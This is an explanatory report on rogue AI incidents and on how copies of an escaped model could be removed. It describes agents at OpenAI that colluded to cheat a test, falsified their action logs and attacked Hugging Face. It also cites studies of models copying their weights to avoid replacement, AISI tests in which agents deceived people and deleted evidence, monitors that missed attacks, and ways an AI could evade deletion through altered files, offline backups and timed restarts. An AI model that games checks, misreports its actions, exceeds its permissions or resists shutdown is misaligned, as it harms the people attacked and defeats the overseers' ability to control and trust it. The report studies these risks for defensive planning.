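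OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared software service. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. On 11 July, agents began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

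The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the puzzles. But they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a code obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

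The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances, to gather information for the group. Together they reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. Crawley and Tanaka's theory assumes that collaboration brings this kind of benefit, and this is a real example of it, although these agents were cooperating to cheat on a test, not to replicate.

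The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the records that METR examined contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. The investigators had about 1,300 very long records to read and relied for much of the work on AI agents that were often unreliable. Their data missed a small part of the activity, and they did not investigate a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The main sequence of events is well established, but the exact counts are less certain.

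### Breaking out without escaping

Headlines about "escaped" AI conflate several different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes between breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration.

**Breaking in** means getting unauthorised access to someone else's system, as criminals do every day. The agents did this to Hugging Face.

**Breaking out** means getting past the limits of the environment where a developer has placed a system. The agents did this too when they reached beyond their test.

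**Full escape** would mean that an AI system kept running somewhere its developer could not stop it. Sourbut, who uses the Hugging Face attack as the main example, wrote in October that this was still hypothetical. The attack is consistent with that judgement. Activity on the message board fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, as we would expect if the agents depended on OpenAI's computers to keep running.

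**Infiltration** would mean an AI system secretly working against an organisation from the inside. Sourbut calls this hypothetical too, but AI systems may already be capable of a limited version. In May 2026, METR published an assessment of how four leading companies use their unreleased models internally. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarises it as finding that AI models had the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments in pursuit of their own goals. This does not mean that they had done so.

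Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, classes the case that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July as an error in the set-up of a test involving the security company Irregular, and distinguishes it from OpenAI's case, in which the agents exploited weaknesses in their containment. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". If people mistakenly leave a test connected to the outside world, an agent can cause real damage without trying to get out.

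More cases followed in August. AISI reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had acted against real people and organisations during its tests. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, they tried to trick people into adding malicious code to a public software project. Fortune reports that they also created fake profiles, attacked service providers and deleted the evidence. In the same week, OpenAI announced another case of its models hacking companies.

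As of early December 2026, no copy of an AI model is publicly known to have obtained its own compute and kept running after its developer or tester tried to stop it. The public record is good evidence that no large population of such copies exists, because a large population would use a lot of hardware and attract attention. It is weaker evidence against a handful of copies that do little and stay hidden. The investigators at OpenAI had the agents' own records to work from, but they would have no such records for a copy running on a stranger's server.

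### Would an AI copy itself without being told to?

A model that can copy itself may never try to. There is less evidence about whether models will try than about whether they can, and most of it comes from situations that researchers designed to provoke the behaviour.

Palisade's researchers collect several examples of models trying to copy themselves. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computer cluster and were under pressure in their work. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that a new model would replace them. The same year, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80%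 of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. AISI, by contrast, reported that no model spontaneously tried to replicate in its tests up to 2025.

The Hugging Face attack suggests how an AI might try to copy itself without any wish to survive. The agents wanted a passing score, and some joined the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond their assigned tasks. An agent could copy itself for the same kind of reason, to finish a long task that needed more time or compute than it had. No incident so far shows an agent doing this.

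Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, rejects the language of rogue AI and blames the companies for giving language models powerful hacking tools and letting them run for days without watching what they did. Newport calls this "spectacularly negligent" and points to other kinds of AI, such as the protein-folding system AlphaFold, that do not carry this danger. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, instead calls the attack the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching a catastrophically dangerous level. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, fears it might be the last such warning.

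These interpretations are compatible. OpenAI's supervision failed, and better supervision would probably have stopped the agents early. But the failure mattered only because the agents could exploit it and were inclined to. The claim that the agents merely followed orders fits Anthropic's July case better than OpenAI's, since nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack another company.

It is also reasonable to worry that the companies exaggerate the danger. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and its October study warned about open-weight models that compete with them. Dramatic claims about danger can also make a product look powerful. Results that outsiders can check therefore deserve more weight. Palisade has published its code and experiment records, and Guan and colleagues work mainly at universities. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it accepted free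 use of the company's models. It also acknowledged that wanting companies to keep cooperating had affected some decisions about its report's wording.

A person could also direct a model to copy itself when the model has no motive of its own. Watkins, a security expert who commented on the Palisade study for Live Science, saw attackers using such tools as a more immediate worry than AI systems "roaming the internet" on their own. Every model that completed Palisade's test is available to the public, and the smaller open-weight ones run on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

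## Why finding and deleting every copy is hard

If a rogue AI runs only on machines that its developer controls, someone can usually stop it by pulling the plug. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, who calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" because someone can just unplug a cable. Vermeer considers a worldwide cut-off almost impossible.

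Shutting down the machines works when one operator controls them all, knows which ones are running the AI, and acts before the weights are copied elsewhere. The attack on Hugging Face met these conditions, since the agents depended on OpenAI's computers. Even so, the agents went unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, as Axios reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

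Acting in time is the hardest of these conditions to guarantee. *Can we just pull the plug?* argues that a very capable AI would hide its plans until it had escaped, and that companies are slow to switch off systems that earn them money. Vermeer also thinks companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even one that is easy to build.

Once copies are running on other people's machines, no single operator can stop them all. Defenders have to find each machine, identify its owner, and persuade or compel the owner to act. The security firm Sekoia ran into this problem with PlugX, a worm that spreads on USB drives. SecurityWeek reports that Sekoia took over an abandoned server that had controlled the worm, and logged connections from about 2.5 million internet addresses in more than 170 countries. Sekoia could have sent the worm's built-in self-delete command to every infected machine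 that made contact. Because of the legal implications, it left that decision to the authorities in each country, so removal had to wait for them.

### The two conditions for targeted removal

For targeted removal to succeed, defenders must delete copies faster than new ones appear and leave none that can restart the spread. The second condition is much harder to meet because they have to find almost every copy.

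Suppose there are N copies, and the search has the same chance m of missing each one, independently of the others. On average N × m copies survive, and the chance of finding them all is

(1 − m)^N, which is close to e^(−N × m) when m is small.

With 10,000 copies and a 99.9% chance of finding each, m, the chance of missing any given copy, is 0.001. About 10 copies are expected to survive, and the chance of finding all of them is about 1 in 22,000. For a 95% chance of finding them all, m would have to be about 5 in a million, roughly 200 times smaller. If there were only 100 copies, the original search would find them all about 90% of the time.

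If defenders ran a second sweep that was as good as the first and independent of it, 0.01 copies would remain on average, and the chance of deleting every copy would rise to 99%. But if the first sweep missed a copy because the machine's owner refused to cooperate, the second would probably miss it for the same reason. The survivors would also multiply between sweeps. Ten copies that double every 4 days would number about 10,000 again after 40 days.

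**Shared signatures** help defenders. Exact copies of a model have identical weights, so defenders who obtain one copy can compute a short fingerprint of the file and look for it on every machine they can search. Such a search tends to find or miss the copies together. Suppose it has a 99.9% chance of finding every copy and a 0.1% chance of finding none. The average number of survivors is still 10, but the chance of complete success is 99.9% instead of 0.005%. But the fingerprint of an open-weight model also matches the files of its lawful users, so defenders would have to work out which copies were rogue.

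**Variation** among the copies removes much of this advantage. An exact fingerprint no longer matches if even one number in the file changes, and compressing, encrypting or further training a model changes far more than that. Defenders could use looser tests, but these would miss some altered copies and flag some unrelated files. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 copies differ enough that the search has only a 50% chance of finding each one. It will miss about 50 of them, and the chance of finding all 100 is practically zero, even if it finds all of the other 9,900.

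**Back-ups on unplugged drives** are out of reach even if they match a fingerprint, because no program can scan a disconnected drive. Sekoia could remove the PlugX worm from an infected USB drive if the drive was plugged into an infected machine at the right moment, but it could not clean a drive in a drawer or a machine on an isolated network. SC Media quotes Sekoia's warning that the worm can stay on an unplugged USB drive for a long time. *Environments for killing AIs* (2013), an early essay on the problem, describes a scenario in which an AI pays an unsuspecting person to keep some discs and run them on a set date.

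Defenders would also struggle to confirm that they had succeeded. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Ordinary training already puts many copies of a model on different chips and saves many earlier versions. Someone could also extract the weights from secure hardware, which would be much easier for the developer's own staff than for an outsider. A government that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might therefore be unable to prove it to a rival. After trying to delete a rogue AI that had spread, defenders could only wait to see whether it came back.

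### How long malware has survived

Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, shows how slow removal can be even when nobody is resisting. Each infected machine tried to contact 250 new web addresses a day for instructions. A coalition of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, registered or blocked those addresses before the attackers could use them. The attackers responded by raising the number to 50,000 a day, but the group mostly kept up, and the attackers eventually abandoned the worm.

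*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used records of the machines that were still trying to make contact to measure the clean-up in 62 countries. Six years after the group had cut off the attackers, nearly a million machines were still infected. In the median country, the number fell by 37% a year. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

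Software updates and removal tools had been available for years, but they didn't get to many of the machines that were still infected. Conficker disabled Windows updates and blocked access to security websites. Internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others cleaned their machines but were soon infected again. Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, ran national programmes to help people clean their computers, but these had no visible effect on how fast Conficker declined.

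Some infections persist because removing them costs too much. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), a post by a specialist in industrial security, says that companies often find between 10 and 70 different worms when they first monitor their old industrial systems. The infected computers are too old to run modern security software, and taking them offline any time soon would be too dangerous and costly because operations depend on them. A similar problem would arise on a larger scale if people knew where a rogue AI was running but switching off the machine would be too dangerous or costly.

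Mirai, malware that hijacked cameras and routers in 2016, ran only in a device's memory. Restarting the device removed it, but Mirai could soon reinfect the device if the weak password was still in place. Its creators also published the code, and other criminals used it to build new botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices under common control. Arresting the creators did not stop these new botnets.

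When police and companies take down a botnet, they usually seize the servers that control the infected devices and leave the owners to clean up the devices themselves. The results often don't last. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) notes that many routers were still compromised two years after the disruption of the VPNFilter botnet, and that the LockBit extortion group was back a week after an international operation against it. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites research that found most takedowns had little effect after six weeks. It also warns that operators who escape prosecution may rebuild their networks to be more resilient.

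Aisuru, a botnet that grew out of Mirai's code, fits that warning. APNIC's *Botnets never die* (2025) reports that it went quiet in September 2024 after researchers exposed it, then returned in new versions in October and November. In 2025 its operators used it to start Kimwolf, the network of television boxes. After defenders took down some of Kimwolf's servers that December, its developers added a function to withstand such takedowns, according to security researchers at Unit 42, who found the new version in February 2026.

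In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that other botnets had by then copied Kimwolf's way of spreading and were competing for the same devices. Kimwolf was still running months after the authorities acted, and its code fetched orders from the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that no single company can take down (CyberScoop, *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*).

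Takedowns can still prevent a lot of harm. A review of the Conficker Working Group, summarised by SecurityWeek, concluded that the group's greatest achievement was stopping the worm's author from using the botnet to do more damage. The group never fully cleaned up the infections, which the reviewers considered its greatest failure, though they thought the goal might have been unrealistic.

### Where the comparison with malware fails

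A large model would be easier to find than Conficker, which could run on an ordinary home computer without the owner noticing. Barnett points out that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Searching them would cover most of the places where a large model could run well, and their operators are much easier to contact than millions of home users.

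Governments would also probably put far more money and legal pressure into removing an AI that was killing people than they put into removing Conficker. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers ignored Conficker infections because the worm was no longer a threat. The 37% annual decline reflects how slowly neglected infections disappear, and a determined campaign could remove copies much faster.

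An AI could be harder to remove in other respects. Conficker survived for years after its operators had left, without changing its behaviour. Kimwolf changed only because people rewrote its code, and police could arrest those people. A capable AI could make such changes itself. It could study how defenders found other copies, alter its files, move to new machines before a search reached them, or persuade an owner not to cooperate. Each copy also would not need orders from a central server, so defenders could not disable them all by seizing a server.

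Vermeer has explored the speculative idea that defenders could use AI "hunter/killer" agents to track down and disrupt a rogue system. These agents could work much faster than human investigators, but they would need permission to enter other people's machines or have to break in. Defenders who let the agents spread on their own would also need a way to recall them.

The comparison with malware probably overstates how hard it would be to remove large models, at least from well-run data centres. It fits small models on household devices much better, because they would run on the same neglected hardware as Kimwolf. However, small models would probably be less able to adapt than large ones.

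### What companies and governments could switch off

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced an AI monitor that reads its agents' reasoning and alerts staff if something looks dangerous, Axios reported in September 2026. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

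Anthropic has put more effort into detecting sabotage than into automatic shutdown. It tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in every trial and reliably caught only eight. Researchers from METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking the system. A shutdown system can only respond to what its monitors detect, so shutting down quickly is of little use if the monitoring is weak.

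Agent Kill Switch, a product from the software company MuleSoft, can stop a single request, an agent or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials that agents need to use other services. This could disable an agent that rents its model and tools, but not a copy that has its own weights and hardware and needs no such credentials. In the replication tests in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), for example, the developer of a closed model could have cut off every copy that used it. Other copies ran open-weight models on four data-centre chips each, and no developer could have cut those off.

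The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in July, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models and cut off users' access to them. After a serious incident, the government could order a company to do so, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The bill was still in committee in mid-September. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch that month, as Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

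The American bill would help most before an AI escapes. By default, it covers a company only if it offers others a model that cost more than $100 million to train and earns at least $500 million a year from that model. If a stolen copy were running on a criminal's server, there would be no such company to receive a shutdown order. The bill also requires a company to preserve the model's weights after such an order. Investigators would need the weights to find out what went wrong, but even a successful shutdown would then leave a back-up.

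**Cloud providers.** Companies that rent out computers can suspend a customer's account, disconnect a server and delete the data on it. A few large providers acting together could therefore remove many running copies of a large model quickly. But a rogue AI could avoid detection by using a false identity or an honest customer's account. Providers also have no control over machines that aren't theirs, such as a company's private servers, a hijacked television box or a data centre in a country that shelters the AI.

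**Off-switches in chips.** A chip could be built to stop working unless it regularly received a valid licence. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed such a system for advanced AI chips. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a similar proposal, in which a small extra processor would hold a cryptographic certificate that a regulator had to renew periodically. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that the signal could arrive every minute.

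Licences have a big advantage over searching, because defenders could stop a copy without finding it. If they withheld the signal from a group of chips, every copy on those chips would stop, including any that nobody knew about. But all the lawful work on those chips would stop too. Defenders who could not tell which chips a rogue AI was using might have to disable so many that targeted removal became a technological reset.

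A licence system would also not cover chips sold before it began, chips made by countries that refused to join, or the ordinary processors in household devices. Smuggled chips would matter less if they still needed a licence and nobody could disable the mechanism. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attacks. The system would also be a target for hackers, who could shut down other people's computers if they took control of the licences. A repressive government could use the licences against projects it disliked. Licensing would not destroy a back-up, but it could leave fewer places to run it.

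### Whether a few survivors matter

Defenders may not need to delete every copy if they can keep the remaining copies from doing much. *Environments for killing AIs* counts an AI as "killed" once it can no longer be a threat, even if some of its files survive. It argues that defenders could ignore most devices and protect only the "serious" ones, those with enough processing power, storage and network access to be useful. It estimated in 2013 that there were about a million of these, counting each office or campus network as one. The Conficker Working Group similarly kept attackers from using millions of machines that stayed infected.

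How much harm surviving copies of an AI could do depends on how much hardware that harm requires. A handful of copies could not compete with a major AI company, but other kinds of harm need much less hardware. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of only a few chips can run it. If such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, one surviving copy might be enough to do so.

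Back-ups that escape deletion could also sit unused for years before being restarted. Suppose that ten remain, and that each has a 5% chance per year of being restarted, independently of the others. The chance that at least one restarts is 40% in the first year and 92% over five years. Finding and deleting five of them would lower the five-year chance only to 72%.

However, defenders would be in a better position after a restart than at the height of the spread. They would face one copy, or perhaps a few dozen if they were slow to notice, and they would already know its fingerprint and some of its methods. With so few copies, an ordinary search would have a good chance of finding them all. People could therefore tolerate surviving back-ups, but only if they kept watching for restarts for as long as a usable back-up might exist. For a model that needs only a few chips, they would have to monitor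 even small clusters around the world, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

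## Shutting down networks, power or computers to remove an AI

Defenders who cannot find every copy of a rogue AI could disable the computers, networks or power supplies that the copies need. This technological reset could stop even copies that nobody knew about, but it would also stop hospitals, payment systems and anything else that used the same infrastructure.

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three ways to act against an AI on a global scale: setting off nuclear weapons at high altitude, shutting down the internet, and releasing AI programs to fight the rogue AI. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government.

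### High-altitude nuclear bursts

The aim of exploding a nuclear weapon in space would be to wreck the computers that a rogue AI was using, over a wide area and almost at once. The explosion does no immediate harm to people on the ground, but its radiation interacts with the atmosphere and creates an electromagnetic pulse, a brief and very strong field that produces high voltages in wires. Those voltages can disrupt or destroy connected electronics.

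At its strongest, the pulse's electric field reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. That produces 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could permanently damage small components attached to it. Metal walls without windows would make the field inside a building ten times weaker, reducing the voltage in the same antenna to about 50. Masonry and concrete give less but still significant protection, and many devices have some built-in protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks that large computing facilities may be especially well shielded, and that nobody could know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

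The attack would also require many weapons. A single burst produces a field close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 bursts. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The bursts could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long.

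Weaker fields would reach much further. Long wires pick up more energy than short ones, so power lines are more exposed than servers inside a building, and a pulse might black out a country while leaving many of its computers intact. An AI in a data centre with its own generators could keep running after the people around it had lost power. Back-ups on unplugged drives would probably survive too, since they have no long cables attached.

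This makes one of Vermeer's conditions especially hard to meet. The attack would have to harm the AI's ability to reach its goals more than it harmed people's ability to survive and keep fighting the AI. If the AI recovered first, people would have destroyed the power, communications and computers they needed for the next attempt.

Other governments might also mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer warns that without communication among governments and a credible signal of intent, the attack would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and that even partner nations might respond in kind. The United States would be using nuclear weapons to cripple other countries' infrastructure, and a government that saw the first burst could not know whether the next missile was aimed at a city. Spacing the bursts out would give governments more time to decide to retaliate.

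Warning other governments first would reduce this danger, but they might suspect that the AI had faked the warning. If they did believe it, they could switch off their own data centres, which would do much less damage than a nuclear burst. The attack would be safest, but also least necessary, when other governments were willing to cooperate. Vermeer concludes that the attack may not be a viable option.

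### Shutting down the internet

The internet consists of many separately run networks, so it has no central switch. A government that wanted to shut it down could interfere with how those networks route traffic, with the system that turns domain names into addresses, or with the physical connections.

Networks constantly exchange routing information, which shows the addresses each can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew this information at the same time, most of the internet would become unreachable. The United States would need control of nearly all those companies, most of which are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would also detect such a large change and probably start to reverse it. Meanwhile, a capable AI might set up its own routes through machines it controlled.

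The domain name system translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in US territory, and the others have theirs in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks this might make the system the easier target. If the root servers were shut down, most lookups would fail only after about a day, because other servers keep temporary copies of the records. The greater weakness is that an AI could store the numerical addresses and do without names. Most people could not, so the shutdown might hinder them more than it hindered the AI.

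**Physical connections.** The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 exchange points around the world, where networks pass traffic to each other. More than 600 undersea cables were in use or planned in early 2025, and such cables reportedly carry over 99% of the traffic between continents. Disabling the busiest exchange points and cables would disrupt most traffic. But Vermeer considers complete disconnection physically impossible in the time available, because satellites, connections within countries and companies' private networks would remain. Even the attempt would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

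Slow connections would hinder the copying of a large model much more than that of an agent that rents its model. Over a surviving link of one megabit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days to transfer, while the agent's 50 kilobytes of files would take less than half a second. Short messages between copies would also get through quickly. A partial shutdown could therefore stop a large model from spreading while its existing copies kept working together.

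Even a complete shutdown of the internet would contain the AI without deleting it. An agent that rents its model from a company over the internet would stop, because it could no longer reach the model. But a copy with its own weights would keep running as long as its computer had power, and it could still control any equipment connected to that computer. Defenders would have to find these copies without the internet, so they could not scan distant machines, send out software updates or easily compare findings.

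People use the internet to run industrial equipment, financial systems, public safety services, traffic control and military operations. Vermeer expects that shutting down the internet without preparation would cause massive economic harm and significant harm to people's well-being, depending on which services failed and for how long.

### Releasing programs to fight the AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of program that could spread to the computers a rogue AI was using. One kind, digital vermin, would copy itself rapidly and use up processing time, leaving less for the AI. It would resemble cryptojacking, except that the calculations would be useless. The programs would have to break into new machines and adapt quickly enough to survive the AI's attempts to remove them. An off-switch would let people recover their computers afterwards, but the AI might find the switch and use it. The computers'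 owners would also lose processing time, so a successful release would do some of the same harm as a shutdown.

The other kind is the hunter/killer AI, which would delete the rogue AI's copies. It would have to break into machines, defeat an opponent that adapts, and stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may conflict.

A hunter AI that had to wait for human approval at every step would be slower than a rogue AI that didn't. One that could choose its own targets, rewrite its own code and resist removal would have most of the abilities that made the rogue AI hard to remove. It might delete lawful systems by mistake, and its makers would have to hunt down its copies too. But the defenders would have more compute. The rogue AI might be limited to hijacked machines, while the hunters could use entire data centres. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions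 needed to keep the hunters under control.

Researchers disagree about when to use programs that hunt down and delete the AI. Vermeer outlines a strategy that starts with these programs, moves on to an internet shutdown, and keeps nuclear bursts as a last resort. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, would cut off the AI's computers, networks or power before using the programs, because hunting is too slow to halt an emergency. Starting with the programs gives the AI time to spread, but after a shutdown they can no longer travel over the internet. Defenders could install them in major data centres before any crisis, though the AI could then study them or take them over.

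### What RAND concluded

Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools may not work against an AI that has spread around the world, even if governments accept a great deal of damage. Vermeer also concluded that governments could reduce the risk by coordinating and planning before a crisis, and that prevention is even more important because good tools for stopping such an AI probably don't exist.

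These conclusions cover only measures that could have worldwide effects and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or splitting a network into sections, and any attempt to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. He also describes the study as preliminary and the fighting programs as highly speculative. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that one government could quickly remove a widespread AI, but it provides much less evidence about what many governments could do with a plan they had rehearsed.

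### What a reset would cost

The damage from shutting down networks, power or computers to remove an AI depends mainly on what stops and for how long. There appears to be no published estimate of the damage from doing this deliberately worldwide, but accidents and models of infrastructure failure give some idea of how large it would be.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total, according to Microsoft. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

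If losses rose in proportion to the number of machines affected, crashing every Windows computer would cost those companies more than $540 billion. This rough estimate could be too high because CrowdStrike's customers included many large companies, so the machines that failed were probably more important than average. It could also be too low because people were able to repair those machines fairly quickly while nearly all the others still worked, which would not be possible in a reset.

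Deloitte estimated in 2016 that shutting down the internet alone would cost a highly connected country $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. For the United States, with about 340 million people, that comes to roughly $800 million a day, or about 1% of the country's daily output. A worldwide shutdown today would almost certainly cost the United States more, because businesses and public services depend more on the internet than they did in 2016, and because it would also disrupt the foreign banks, suppliers and cloud companies that keep working when only one country goes offline.

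Losing electricity is worse, because almost everything else needs it. An ice storm in southern China in 2008 caused widespread power failures, which disrupted water supplies, railways, medical services and supply chains. According to *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024), food prices rose in 11 provinces and direct economic losses reached as much as 156 billion yuan (about $22 billion at the time), although the ice itself caused some of the damage. The rest of China could still send help, but after a global reset there would be no unaffected region to send it.

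The greatest danger in a long blackout is hunger. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models how food supplies depend on electricity, fuel, the internet, transport and workers, and tests the model on Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. In the model, a cyberattack on the US power grid could seriously disrupt food supplies, but sharing food fairly might prevent famine. If recovery took a year after a high-altitude nuclear explosion, famine could be widespread.

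A year is not an extreme assumption for that kind of damage. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) notes that large power transformers are often custom-made and take 12 to 24 months to produce. The researchers estimated how a worldwide loss of electricity and industry would affect the four crops that provide 57% of the calories people eat. They fitted a statistical model to worldwide data on yields, climate, soil, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, then reduced the inputs that depend on industry.

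In the first year, farmers still have fuel for their machines and about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides, but no electric pumps for irrigation. From the second year, those stocks are gone, and farmers rely on manure and working animals.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
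| Rice | 32% | 35% |

The simple average of the second-year falls in yield is 43%. These crops supply 57% of the world's calories, so the world would lose about a quarter of its calories, enough to feed two billion people, even if every other food were unaffected. Yields could fall much further in some areas, including by up to 75% in parts of central Europe. In Africa, where farming depends less on industry, the average fall is about 26%.

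These figures may be too low. The researchers could not include the loss of improved crop varieties, and they assumed that farmers would still receive some supplies and food would still reach people. But much of the world's corn and soybeans now feeds animals, and people could eat those crops instead.

Some earlier research was much more hopeful. *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* (Cole et al., 2016) concluded that methods that need no industry could feed everyone on Earth several times over. *Non food needs if industry is disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly everyone could also have water, shelter, medicine and transport in the short and medium term. These results show that mass starvation would not be inevitable, but it could still happen. To prevent it, farmers would need the right tools, seeds and knowledge within months, and governments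 would have to move food to hungry regions without the systems they normally use.

The harm from a shutdown grows much faster than its length. A few days without the internet would mostly cost money, though some people would die because emergency services and hospitals could not work normally. A year without electricity could kill a large share of the world's population. A planned power cut would do less lasting damage than an electromagnetic pulse that cut off as much power, because operators could turn the undamaged equipment back on when they wanted to, but it would also leave the AI's computers undamaged.

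### Why the AI could come back

People cannot leave the power off forever, and back-ups can outlast a blackout. When computers start again, someone may restart the AI, or a machine may do so automatically. Gruetzemacher therefore distinguishes containing an AI from neutralising it, and warns that the threat may return at nearly its original size if people lift the containment too early.

An AI could prepare for a shutdown. Gruetzemacher describes a scenario in which it splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the shutdown is ending, the program restarts the AI. The new copies might run slowly, but they could learn from how people responded to the first attempt. Nobody has shown that an AI could do all of this. But even an AI that made no such plans could return if a company restored its data from an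 ordinary back-up that included the AI.

This affects whether a reset is worth attempting. Under the earlier comparison, an attempt is worthwhile if q × L is greater than C, where q is the chance of success, L the loss if the AI stays, and C the removal cost. A reset succeeds only if the AI does not return. Suppose that L is 100 and each reset costs 30, but only one in five removes the AI for good. Then q × L is 20, which is less than the cost, so a single reset is not worthwhile. Repeating the reset every time the AI returned would take five attempts on average, at a total cost of 150. The delay from each reset might still be valuable if people used it to find a less costly method.

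Gruetzemacher mentions two ways to be almost certain that the AI would not return. People could keep part of the shutdown in place indefinitely, for example by restoring power but not networks, or they could replace the computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks they would be unlikely to choose replacement unless the AI had already brought them close to an existential catastrophe.

Replacement would be slow because engineers would have to start with hardware and software they could trust. Wiping a computer's drive is not enough if the AI has altered the firmware, the basic software stored in the machine's chips. Engineers would need new machines, or old ones whose firmware they could check with equipment the AI had never accessed. They would also need copies of operating systems and essential programs from before the AI escaped, preferably stored offline on discs that can't be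 rewritten.

A digital signature can show that a program has not changed since its maker signed it, but the signature is of little use if the AI has stolen the maker's signing key. Old programs would also contain the weaknesses the AI exploited. Engineers would have to fix these before connecting the machines, or a single surviving copy of the AI could take the machines over again.

People would also want their data back, including medical records, bank balances and maps of water pipes. Weights could be hidden among these files, since a compressed small model is no larger than a long video. Engineers could restore the data to machines that run only approved programs, so that nothing could load the weights. Approving programs would be simple for a water pump's controls but much harder for the computers of millions of businesses and homes, which run a huge variety of software.

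Rebuilding would probably start with small, separate networks for power stations, hospitals, food distribution and government. Engineers would connect two of these networks only after checking both. The factories that make new chips and network equipment would have to be among the first to restart, but they need many computers to operate. Building clean replacements would be easier if one region had escaped the AI, or if a country had stored enough clean machines to restart a factory.

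For an open-weight model, even this would not be enough unless governments also dealt with the copies that lawful users hold.

### Smaller shutdowns

A full reset is the extreme case. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by severity. The mildest disrupt no more than a single data centre. The next shut down groups of data centres, cut parts of the network or disable robots. The most severe shut down electricity and production. Gruetzemacher expects these would harm billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water, and would reserve them for when an AI was about to take power from humanity.

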